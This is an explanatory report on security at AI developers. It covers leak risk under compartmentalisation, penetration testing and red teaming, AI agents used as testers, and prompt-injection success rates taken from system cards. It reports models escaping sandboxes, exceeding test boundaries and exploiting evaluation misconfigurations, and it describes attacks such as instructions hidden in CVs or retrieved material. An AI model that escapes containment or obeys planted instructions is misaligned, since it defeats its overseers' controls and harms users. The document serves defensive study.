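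In practice, leaks are not independent. For example, several members of a team may leave for the same rival and all take the secret with them. If each person's own risk is still 0.1 per cent, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one leak in a given year, because the leaks tend to happen together. But a group can take a more complete set of secrets than one person could.

A determined spy changes the calculation more, because a foreign intelligence service that wants a method known to only 40 people can concentrate on those 40. If this raised each person's risk from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 18 per cent. That is still better than 33 per cent, but the gain is much smaller than the simple calculation suggests. Keeping the list of those people secret makes them harder to target, which is a good reason for the level 5 rule that Dr Chen does not know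 who works in ALPINE.

The list of people who know a secret also grows over time, because those who leave the company still know it. If a fifth of a 40-person team leaves every year and the company replaces them, 80 people will know the secret after five years, although only 40 still work on it. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak will have nearly doubled, to 7.7 per cent. Former employees may also be more likely to leak than current ones, since the company can no longer supervise them and they may work for a competitor.

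A secret can also be stolen without involving anyone on the list. If a company keeps all its documents on one server, an intruder who takes over the server gets the secret, however few people are supposed to know it. If the chance of this is 5 per cent each year, the total risk is about 36 per cent with 400 readers and 8.7 per cent with 40. It would still be 5 per cent with no readers, so a company with a short list may gain more from protecting the server than from shortening the list further.

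Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI coding assistant with access to a whole company's code may also show part of a secret to someone who has no permission to see it. This can happen by accident, for instance when an engineer asks for help with a slow program and the assistant suggests another team's unpublished method. If all 4,000 employees at a company can use such an assistant, any of them could learn a secret meant for only 40 authorised people.

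A developer can reduce the risk of an assistant revealing secrets by letting it search only the files that the person asking may open. This does not work if the developer has trained the assistant on the secret material, because what the model learned is available to everyone who uses it. RAND recommends keeping a model trained on sensitive material within the same security boundary as that material. At level 4, RAND would also ban coding assistants that send data to outside companies. A company that runs its own assistant would still have to control access between its compartments.

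Security monitoring can raise the same difficulty. Anthropic plans to use an AI system to search for insider threats. The system may well catch someone who collects secrets, but it also has to read across compartments, so it would need at least as much protection as the most sensitive compartment it reads.

### Slower research and fewer reviewers

According to SiliconANGLE, tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development. City AM also mentions frustration among some teams. Neither gives a figure for the delay. RAND does not estimate how much each security level would slow research, but it expects the constraints to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how an organisation works at levels 4 and 5.

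At level 1, Dr Chen can read the recipe in a few minutes and ask a colleague about anything she doesn't understand, while at level 5 each follow-up question may need two researchers, a security officer and another physical transfer. She may also not know what to ask, because good research ideas often come from noticing something in another team's work. RAND considers the ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly difficult for AI research, which often combines methods from several areas.

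Compartments can also hide mistakes. If 40 people can examine a method instead of 400, a badly designed experiment is more likely to go unnoticed. Two teams may spend months on the same problem because neither knows about the other. These losses are hard to measure, since a company rarely learns what objections an excluded colleague would have raised.

The loss matters more when the excluded colleague works on safety. A safety researcher who receives only a summary has to trust the team that wrote it. That team may want its project to go ahead, and it may also leave out something important because it didn't recognise the danger. A developer that counts secrecy as a safety measure should therefore be reluctant to exclude its own safety staff from a compartment.

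Adding safety reviewers to a need-to-know list raises the risk of a leak fairly little in the simple calculation. If five reviewers join a list of 40 people, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 3.9 to 4.4 per cent. The risk is higher if the same reviewers sit on every list, because they then know more than anyone else and become obvious targets. RAND's level 5 rules would not allow shared reviewers for the top compartments, so each compartment would need its own. Nobody could then directly compare two top projects, even if a method from one became dangerous only in combination with a method from the other.

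RAND also says that at level 5 the restrictions should have no exceptions, even when systems are down or during a critical operational problem. This closes a common way around security rules, but it could prevent the people best able to fix a dangerous fault from reaching it. A developer would have to plan for such emergencies, for example by putting the necessary experts in each compartment.

### Travel, privacy and suspicion

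The strictest rules also affect employees' lives outside work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as follows, with each level adding to the one before.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Company devices only | Only from a few approved office locations | None on protected secrets |
| Travel | No special limits listed | Advance approval for staff with access | Security review and senior approval for risky trips, with some possibly banned |
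| Monitoring | Software that looks for unusual behaviour, and random checks of workspaces | Combined records of building entry, travel, meetings and communications | As level 4 |
| Private life | Background screening of new staff in sensitive roles | Disclosure of relationships that could create conflicts or coercion | Possibly living on or next to the site |

Level 4 also includes searches when people leave secure areas, and company review of papers, blog posts and social media that might touch on secrets. Each rule addresses a real threat. For example, intelligence services have used romantic relationships to get information, and an employee under pressure may need help before a spy can exploit that pressure. But few software engineers would expect to report their relationships to an employer, and some would presumably leave, which would increase the number of former employees who know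 secrets.

The Decoder relays reports that employees of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely abroad. China also reportedly advised AI professionals to avoid non-essential trips to the United States and its allies. Such limits make it harder for foreign intelligence services to approach researchers, but they also keep researchers from many conferences where they could learn from others.

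Stricter security can also direct suspicion at people because of their background. OpenAI reportedly tightened its rules, including what OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* called "enhanced vetting of staff". According to Design & Reuse, a trade website that summarised the reports, several insiders and observers worried that the policies might alienate employees of Asian descent and that staff might face undue scrutiny because of their nationality. The website's article does not document a case of discrimination.

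At RAND's level 5, researchers would be excluded because of their nationality even if no manager were prejudiced. Only people with clearance from a single country, such as "cleared U.S. persons", could see the top secrets, and the developer would not routinely share them with foreign nationals. OpenAI legally can't refuse to employ people because of their nationality, so this would probably require government involvement. The restriction would also exclude some of the best-qualified researchers, including people who may have invented the secret methods.

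Suspecting employees because of their national origin is unfair, and it also weakens security. An employee who thinks the security team suspects everyone with a Chinese name may not report a strange message from someone in China. A company that concentrates on one group may also overlook a threat from another, since money and resentment can motivate people of any nationality. Monitoring what people do with sensitive files is a better use of attention than guessing their loyalty from their origin.

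Secrecy can also put pressure on whistleblowers. At level 2, RAND recommends that staff be able to report security concerns without fear of reprisal, which makes sense because employees often notice weaknesses before managers do. At level 4, however, the company monitors communications, marks documents so it can trace them, and reviews what staff publish. The same measures that would catch someone sending a training recipe to a rival could also identify someone sending evidence of a safety problem to a regulator.

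The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI shows how difficult the distinction can be. Fortune (2024) reported that the alleged reason was leaking information to journalists. Other employees could not easily judge whether his memo to the board about weak security had also played a part, and this uncertainty may discourage some of them from raising concerns.

A reporting system also needs people who are allowed to hear the complaint. A researcher in ALPINE who thinks its method is dangerous can't explain why to a safety officer who isn't on ALPINE's list. A developer could clear a small independent group to receive complaints from every compartment, though this group would have to be an exception to RAND's level 5 rule. RAND's recommendation doesn't address this problem. It also refers to security concerns, so a developer would have to decide separately how to handle concerns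 about a model's safety.

### Which secrets are worth the cost?

RAND's experts who discussed the matter largely agreed that secrets need compartments, that insiders and human spies are among the main risks, and that levels 1 and 2 describe sensible basic security. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential for defending against states.

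Each group may have been drawing on the attacks it knew best. Intelligence officers have seen operations that companies never hear about, but they may be used to organisations that can accept very high costs. In one publicly known case, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside in 1945, and American intelligence did not find the device until 1952. The case shows that a state could bug an embassy for years, but not that a particular AI developer faces the same effort.

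The experts also argued about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify measures that would seriously reduce productivity. They mostly agreed on the facts, and neither side generally denied the threat or the lost productivity. A panel with more AI researchers might have estimated a larger loss, but it would still have had to decide whether the secrets justified it.

The answer depends heavily on how long a secret would stay valuable. Other researchers may discover a method within weeks, after which there is little left to protect. With a 0.1 per cent yearly chance per person, the total risk over different periods is:

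| Time before others find the method | 400 people know it | 40 people know it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| One year | 33% | 3.9% |
| Three years | 70% | 11% |

For a method that would otherwise stay secret for eight weeks, cutting the access list to 40 people prevents a leak only about one time in 18, and the company loses at most eight weeks of its lead if the method leaks. It might lose more than that because the restriction slows its own research. For a method that would otherwise stay secret for three years, the shorter list prevents a leak more than half the time and may preserve years of advantage. Strict compartments therefore make much more sense for a few unusual breakthroughs than for the steady flow of small improvements.

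It is hard to tell the two apart in advance. Researchers may overestimate how original their work is, especially if rivals are also keeping their results secret. Releasing a product can also expose a well-guarded secret early. OpenAI kept o1 inside a tent, but its general approach was visible once people could use the model. DeepSeek released a reasoning model the following January. OpenAI says DeepSeek copied from its models, so the case does not show how quickly a competitor would have found the same methods without copying.

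Developers also have to prepare for the highest security levels long before they know which secrets will need them. RAND warns that isolated sites and staff clearances can take years to arrange, much longer than many methods stay secret. A company that waits for a breakthrough worth protecting at level 5 will probably be too late. RAND therefore advises developers that might need level 5 to start planning early and to talk to the national security community, even if they never use it.

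## How do AI developers test their own defences?

Developers look for weaknesses in their defences by having people, and increasingly AI systems, attack their networks with permission. Approval rules, network blocks and compartments can fail even when their design seems sound. In September 2026, a single wrong setting apparently let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet.

The standard text on this work is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). It was written for federal agencies, but other organisations may use it. The procedure doesn't depend on the guide's lists of tools, which are long out of date.

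### The steps of a penetration test

Penetration testers first get written permission, because without it their actions would usually be a crime. They and the organisation agree on a plan, signed by senior management, that lists which systems they may attack, which are off limits, what they may do and during what hours. If someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too, so a developer that trains models on rented computers may need its cloud provider's agreement. The plan also covers what to do if the testers find a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that they stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds.

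The testers then find out which computers and services exist, a stage called reconnaissance, and compare them with databases of known weaknesses. Automated scanners do much of this quickly. People working by hand are slower but can find new or obscure weaknesses that scanners miss.

A scanner can only identify possible weaknesses, so the testers try to exploit them to see what an intruder would gain. A badly configured server may hold nothing of value, or a password to the storage for a model's weights. Each success can reveal more of the network, and the testers often return to reconnaissance from there. They can stop just before a step that would cause damage, because they have already shown that an intruder could take it.

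After a penetration test, the testers write a report that describes each weakness, rates its severity and recommends a repair. They should tell the developer about anything critical immediately, without waiting to finish the report. They should also look for causes. If ten computers lack security updates, fixing the process that missed them helps more than updating those ten.

Staff try each repair on a test system, get approval for the change and install it. Testers then repeat the original test exactly, which according to Scarfone and colleagues is the only way to confirm a repair. An organisation can save money by instead having staff sign a statement that they made the repairs, but then nobody checks the repairs. In October 2026, OpenAI's repairs after the review by METR and Redwood Research had not yet had such a check.

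Because penetration tests are expensive and can disrupt working systems, Scarfone and colleagues thought one a year might be enough, with cheaper scans in between. That seems too infrequent for a training environment. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research infrastructure usually changed several times a day, so the results of a yearly test would soon be out of date.

### Red teams, bug bounties and audits

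A penetration test usually tries to find many weaknesses within an agreed scope, often with the knowledge of the staff who run the systems. A red team imitates a particular adversary with a particular goal and also tests whether anyone notices. Scarfone and colleagues call testing "covert" when senior management knows about it but the IT staff do not. Covert testing gives a better picture of everyday security, because administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an announced test and loosen them again afterwards.

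Covert testing by a red team is slower and costs more than a penetration test, because the testers have to avoid being noticed. It also misses many weaknesses, since a team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others. A penetration test is therefore better for a developer that wants a list of things to repair. But a penetration test might not have shown Google whether anyone would notice an employee copying confidential files for about a year, as Linwei Ding did, while a red team could have tried copying files to find out.

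A bug bounty is open to outsiders and pays them only if they find a vulnerability. In March 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. A bounty runs all year and attracts people with many skills, but most of them can attack only what they can reach from the internet, so developers learn little from it about what an intruder could do from inside the research network. Developers may also have to compete with other buyers for the vulnerabilities. In RAND's OC4 category, which covers the standard operations of leading states, attackers have up to $10 million for one operation, a hundred times OpenAI's top reward.

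An audit mostly uses records and interviews to check whether an organisation follows its own rules or an outside standard. An auditor could confirm that two people approved every request to read model weights but not discover that both approve whatever a colleague asks for. This limit applies whether the developer commissions the audit or a law requires it.

Developers can use their own staff for these tests or hire outsiders. An internal team knows the systems and can work on them all year, but it may share its colleagues' blind spots. Scarfone and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest if the same person assesses a system and is responsible for fixing it. Outsiders bring an independent view, but they need access to sensitive details, which is awkward for a company with strict need-to-know rules. A good tester learns how to reach the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the test report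 could follow the same steps. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting test data and keeping it apart from the everyday network.

Choosing a competent outside tester is also difficult. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets standards for penetration tests through its CHECK scheme, but it designed the scheme for government departments, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. Many AI developers fall outside those groups and have to judge a tester's skill in some other way.

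### An exercise that starts from a researcher's account

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an intruder who took over one researcher's account could steal an unreleased model. It could use what Scarfone and colleagues call an insider scenario, in which testers start inside the network with an ordinary employee's access and information and try to gain more. The developer creates an account for a fictional researcher on a real team, with the roles a new member would normally get.

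The testers should target a dummy file instead of the real weights. The developer fills this file with random numbers and protects it in the same way as the weights. The testers' first goal is to open the file, and their second is to copy it to a computer outside the network. Keeping the goals separate shows whether the access controls or the outbound controls failed. The dummy should also be as large as the real file, because a small one might leave the network before an alarm for large transfers could go off.

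Training jobs in progress, customers' data, colleagues' private messages and the cloud provider's own systems are also off limits. If the testers find that they could alter a training job, they record the finding and stop.

The developer writes down in advance which alerts it expects, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a missing one did not matter.

| What the testers do | What should happen | If nothing happens |
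|---|---|---|
| Sign in from an unfamiliar computer | The login system flags the session | A thief could use a stolen account unnoticed |
| Ask for a role the researcher's project does not need | An approver asks why and refuses | Approval may have become a formality |
| Try to open the dummy file without permission | The storage refuses and alerts security staff | An intruder can keep trying |
| Start copying the file to an unapproved destination | The network blocks the transfer and staff suspend the account | The outbound controls have a gap |

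The test in the second row covers people as much as software. Scarfone and colleagues say that organisations should use the results of such tests to improve security, not to single out individuals. If an approver accepts a vague reason, it may be better to change the request form so that it requires a specific one.

Only a few managers and one trusted coordinator know about the exercise. When security staff raise the alarm, the coordinator checks the testers' log, which gives the time of every action, to make sure a real attack isn't happening at the same time. The coordinator can also stop staff from shutting down a costly training run over a drill. But stepping in too early would spoil the test, since the developer also wants to measure how quickly staff respond.

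The final report records how far the testers got, which control stopped them, when each alert went off and how long staff took to act. If the storage system blocked access to the file but sent no alert, that counts as a partial failure. The report also lists any help the testers received. If they were stuck on the third day and the developer gave them an extra role, readers need to know that before judging what they did with it. Each weakness then gets a named owner and dates for its repair and retest.

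### What developers have disclosed

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that internal and external red teams simulated adversaries to test the security of its research environment. It said an outside consultancy, which it called "leading" but did not name, had also carried out a penetration test there. OpenAI did not publish the scope, length or findings of any of these tests.

The following year it named the security company SpecterOps as a partner that would carry out continuous simulated attacks on its infrastructure, "including corporate, cloud and production environments". The research environment is not on that list, though the wording doesn't rule it out.

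OpenAI has made firmer promises about the services it sells. In contract terms from November 2024, OpenAI says these services undergo a penetration test at least once a year and an independent auditor reviews its security practices every year. Customers can request a summary of the tests and ask whether OpenAI has resolved the issues they found. These terms do not cover the research environment, where the unreleased model weights are.

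OpenAI has also hired outside red teams to get past "all of our defenses" from end to end, but ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* presents this as an effort to stop criminals from misusing the models rather than to prevent theft.

The research environment got more attention after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had used a two-week pause in training partly to have red teams attack its research environments. It said it was also investing in automation that would use its own models to test the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks. It described this work as under way and gave no results.

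A month later, a model got out through a configuration error. Either the August tests missed the error or someone introduced it afterwards. The risk of new errors is the main reason to test continuously. During the pause that followed, OpenAI's own agents broke out of its sandboxes in tests. The result was embarrassing, but it is better evidence of serious testing than the earlier announcements, because the tests found weaknesses and OpenAI made them public.

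Anthropic has described a narrower test, a supervised attempt to escape the sandbox, which it wants done before each cybersecurity evaluation. This checks one sandbox and its settings, but not whether someone with a stolen account could reach the weights.

### AI agents as testers

Continuous testing would be very expensive if people did all of it, so its value depends on how good AI systems are at the work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with people on a working university network of about 8,000 computers. Ten professionals and several AI agents each started with an account that had a student's permissions, much as in the exercise above.

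The study introduced an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that work on different targets at the same time. The score for each weakness combined its technical difficulty with its severity, and testers scored lower if they confirmed a weakness without showing its effect. Ordinary penetration tests give less credit for difficulty, but the better version of ARTEMIS came second both in total score and on severity alone.

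| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

How a model is set up affects its performance. GPT-5 beat half the professionals as part of ARTEMIS but only two in Codex, which stopped after less than 20 minutes. Two other agent systems refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal.

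Lin and colleagues say some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, and nearly half of that version's reports were wrong. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models, not the researcher who watched the agents at all times or the university staff who monitored the network.

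People and agents also missed different weaknesses. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious one that ARTEMIS overlooked because it could not work well with a graphical interface. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a weakness in an old server that all the professionals missed because their browsers would not load its page. A developer would probably learn more from using both people and agents than from using either alone.

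The study had only a few participants and judged ARTEMIS on its first ten hours of work, with a similar limit for the professionals. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. OpenAI funded part of the work with an unrestricted gift. The study's models are also well behind those of 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed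 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. No model had finished before that spring, which is the larger change.

These results support using AI to look for routes through a network, but they are much weaker evidence for using it to test whether defenders would notice an attack. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In July 2026, AISI said its simulated networks still lacked these features. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

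An AI tester also has to stay within the agreed scope. In Lin and colleagues' study, no agent went outside it, and the researchers could stop a run by ending the program, shutting down the agent's computer or cutting the network connection. But in August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests by two outside partners. A human tester who ignores a signed plan can face legal consequences. For an agent, the developer needs to block network access to forbidden systems as well as giving instructions to avoid them.

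### What a clean report does not prove

A report that finds no serious weakness applies only to the systems in its scope. A test limited to OpenAI's training clusters, for example, would not have covered the route through employees' ChatGPT accounts that Hacktron AI reported in July 2026. A test on a separate copy of the network can also miss weaknesses, because copies usually differ from the original.

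Testers also have much less time than a determined attacker. Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests last one or two weeks. A team of four working for two weeks puts in eight person-weeks. RAND describes an OC4 operation as 100 people working for a year, which is about 5,000 person-weeks. A test that finds no weaknesses is therefore good evidence that a developer can resist opportunistic criminals, but weak evidence that it can resist a state.

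The results of a penetration test also depend on chance. The ten professionals in the university study found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13, and most of the weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. A client who had hired just one of these professionals would have missed at least 36 of the weaknesses, and probably others that none of the ten found.

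Repeating a test can find weaknesses that a single run misses, and AI makes repetition cheaper. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular route on each run, ten independent runs will all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But runs by the same model aren't fully independent, because a model that cannot recognise a certain kind of weakness will miss it every time. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was knowing what to look for.

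Much testing also relies on weaknesses that are already public. RAND describes OC5 attackers as having skills years ahead of public knowledge, so a test based on known weaknesses can't rule out a successful attack by them. Scarfone and colleagues add that tests are less likely than reviews of documents and settings to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. This fits Anthropic's experience in 2026, when it searched the records of past evaluations and found misconfigurations that its models had used.

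Outsiders usually don't see the penetration test report, so they can't tell whether the defence was strong or the test was easy. A developer has good reason to keep weaknesses secret until it has repaired them. After that, it could publish how long the testers had, what access they started with, whether they reached their goal and how soon anyone noticed them, without giving an intruder much help. OpenAI already offers its customers a summary of the tests on the services they buy, and it could publish a similar one for its research environment.

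## How does penetration testing of an AI system differ from conventional testing?

AI developers now use AI systems in their own security work. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to suggest access roles, Anthropic uses Claude to help review code changes, and both companies use AI to monitor their agents. An intruder who could manipulate one of these systems might get a request approved or an alarm ignored without breaking into a computer. A penetration test of such a system therefore has to cover the model's behaviour as well as the software around it.

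### The target and the flaw

A conventional penetration test covers code, settings, accounts and networks. A typical flaw is a server without security updates, and testers prove that it matters by using it to gain unauthorised access. An AI system has all of these parts, as well as a model whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line, the text and images the model reads, and the tools it can use, such as email or a code repository.

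*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security staff. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will later look up. If the assistant follows them, it may mark a serious attack as minor and never pass it to a person. The attacker has not stolen a password or changed a database, so a conventional tester might find nothing wrong.

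Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose a wider definition of penetration. It covers any case where an attacker can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that defeats one of the system's objectives. The tester has to state what access and skill they assume the attacker has. Breaking into a server still counts, as one of several ways to defeat an objective.

Testers can apply this definition only if the objectives are specific. For example, a tester can check whether an assistant ever closes a serious alert without an analyst's confirmation, but not whether it is "trustworthy". The definition also excludes mistakes that no attacker caused. If the assistant misjudges an alert on its own, that is a quality problem, which a penetration test is not meant to measure.

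### Prompt injection

The central example of a flaw in a model's behaviour is prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a model receives. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the model reads during its work, such as an email, a web page or a file. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to make the model break its rules.

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw known for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type SQL into a form that asks for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the instruction, so the database never runs the text.

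In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A language model has no separate place for instructions, because it receives one stream of text and repeatedly predicts the next token. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs. An applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may do so because it has no firm boundary between the recruiter's request and the applicant's text.

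Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, or mark outside text as data. These measures make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, but they don't create the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older type of flaw in which an attacker tricks a program into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf.

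He advises developers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow. He also likes a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person would get. Under this rule, a coding assistant would have no access to model weights while reading software packages written by strangers. This applies the principle of least privilege based on where the text came from. It would make some assistants less useful, because they are valuable partly for combining outside documentation with private code.

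Cutting agents off from the live internet does not remove the risk either, because a saved copy of a web page or package still contains any hidden instructions its author wrote. Isolation does make it harder for a hijacked agent to send anything out.

### Attacks that work some of the time

An attack on a conventional software flaw usually works every time under the same conditions. A model's answers vary, so the same attack may fail nine times and then succeed. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

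If an attack has a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for leaks of a shared secret. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attacker may only have to place the attack once, because if 10,000 agents read a web page that contains it, about 100 will follow the planted instructions.

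Testers can easily read too much into a run of failed attempts. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 attempts will all fail. Such a result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 1 per cent. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

Retesting is harder for the same reason. In a conventional test, repeating the original attack once is often enough to check a repair. If an attack on a model worked 1 per cent of the time before a repair, 100 failed attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the repair worked, because there was a 37 per cent chance of that result even without the repair.

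These calculations require independent attempts, which are hard to arrange. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret file by emailing it. The assistant received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the file. The approximation would give an upper limit of 0.05 per cent, but the assistant had processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Irarrázaval had to change the setup to process each email separately. The assistant had also recorded in its notes that the emails were probably part of a security exercise. The result is encouraging, but the 0.05 per cent limit doesn't apply to a single well-made attack in an otherwise normal inbox.

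### Published success rates

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, covers coding, computer use and web browsing. Anthropic tested the agent on simulated tasks, called scenarios, that contained planted instructions. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or computer use scenario and ten at each web browsing scenario. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before it acts.

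| Type of work | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | No successes |

Coding and computer use have almost the same success rate, but their successes were distributed very differently. For computer use, 0.54 per cent is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was therefore about 7.5 per cent, so an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. For coding, the successes were spread over about a third of the scenarios. The average doesn't show this difference, so a reader needs both columns.

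The number of attempts also matters a great deal. The next table compares rates from tests by the security firm Gray Swan with those the formula predicts for independent attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, come from an older test and can't be compared with the others.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
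|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and a persistent attacker keeps failing at the hard ones. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate the risk. Quoting only the rate for one attempt is a much larger error, because it understates the risk. For Opus 5, an attacker was ten times more likely to succeed with 15 attempts than with one.

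Test results for one kind of work are a poor guide to results for another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding test. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. The newer Mythos 5 was hijacked in 0.45 per cent of coding attempts but 29.7 per cent of browser attempts, both without the extra safeguards. A developer that replaces the model inside an assistant therefore has to repeat the tests, even if it hasn't changed the surrounding code.

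Outside observers disagreed about how much the Opus 5 results prove. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* emphasised that no attack succeeded in the browser test with safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) was more cautious, arguing that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The cautious view fits the statistics better. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial, up to about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker with ten attempts. That would still be a large improvement on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, which failed in 81 of the same 129 scenarios.

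Test results also depend on the strength of the attacker. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its coding test used an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models, so one that had practised on Opus 5 might do better. But the attacker had also practised on the exact scenarios in the test, and in real life repeated attempts make detection more likely. The published rate could therefore be too high or too low for a particular company.

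Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared 2026 models and found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on four kinds of agent work, while OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 on one kind and Google published no prompt-injection test for Gemini 3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI later reported a rate of 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol when an attacker hid instructions in material the agent processed. That rate comes from OpenAI's own test environments, so it is neither the probability of a real breach nor comparable with Anthropic's figures.

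Independent tests that use the same method for every model are more useful for comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, publishes results for dozens of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that success rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for an open-weight Nvidia model. Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself, though it also supplies a testing tool to Anthropic and has developed benchmarks with Nvidia.

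### Repairs that only lower the rate

A developer can often repair a conventional flaw completely. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video-processing product with an outdated software component that an attacker could have used to reach the company's internal systems. The product team updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment. Neither the flaw nor the repair involved the AI model.

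Developers can't fix a flaw in a model's behaviour by correcting a faulty line of code, so they usually collect successful attacks and train the model further to resist them. People can't produce enough attacks by hand, so developers increasingly use AI to generate them as well. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, partly because the latest ones did so well on common tests that those tests no longer revealed much.

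A large collection of attacks may have little variety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

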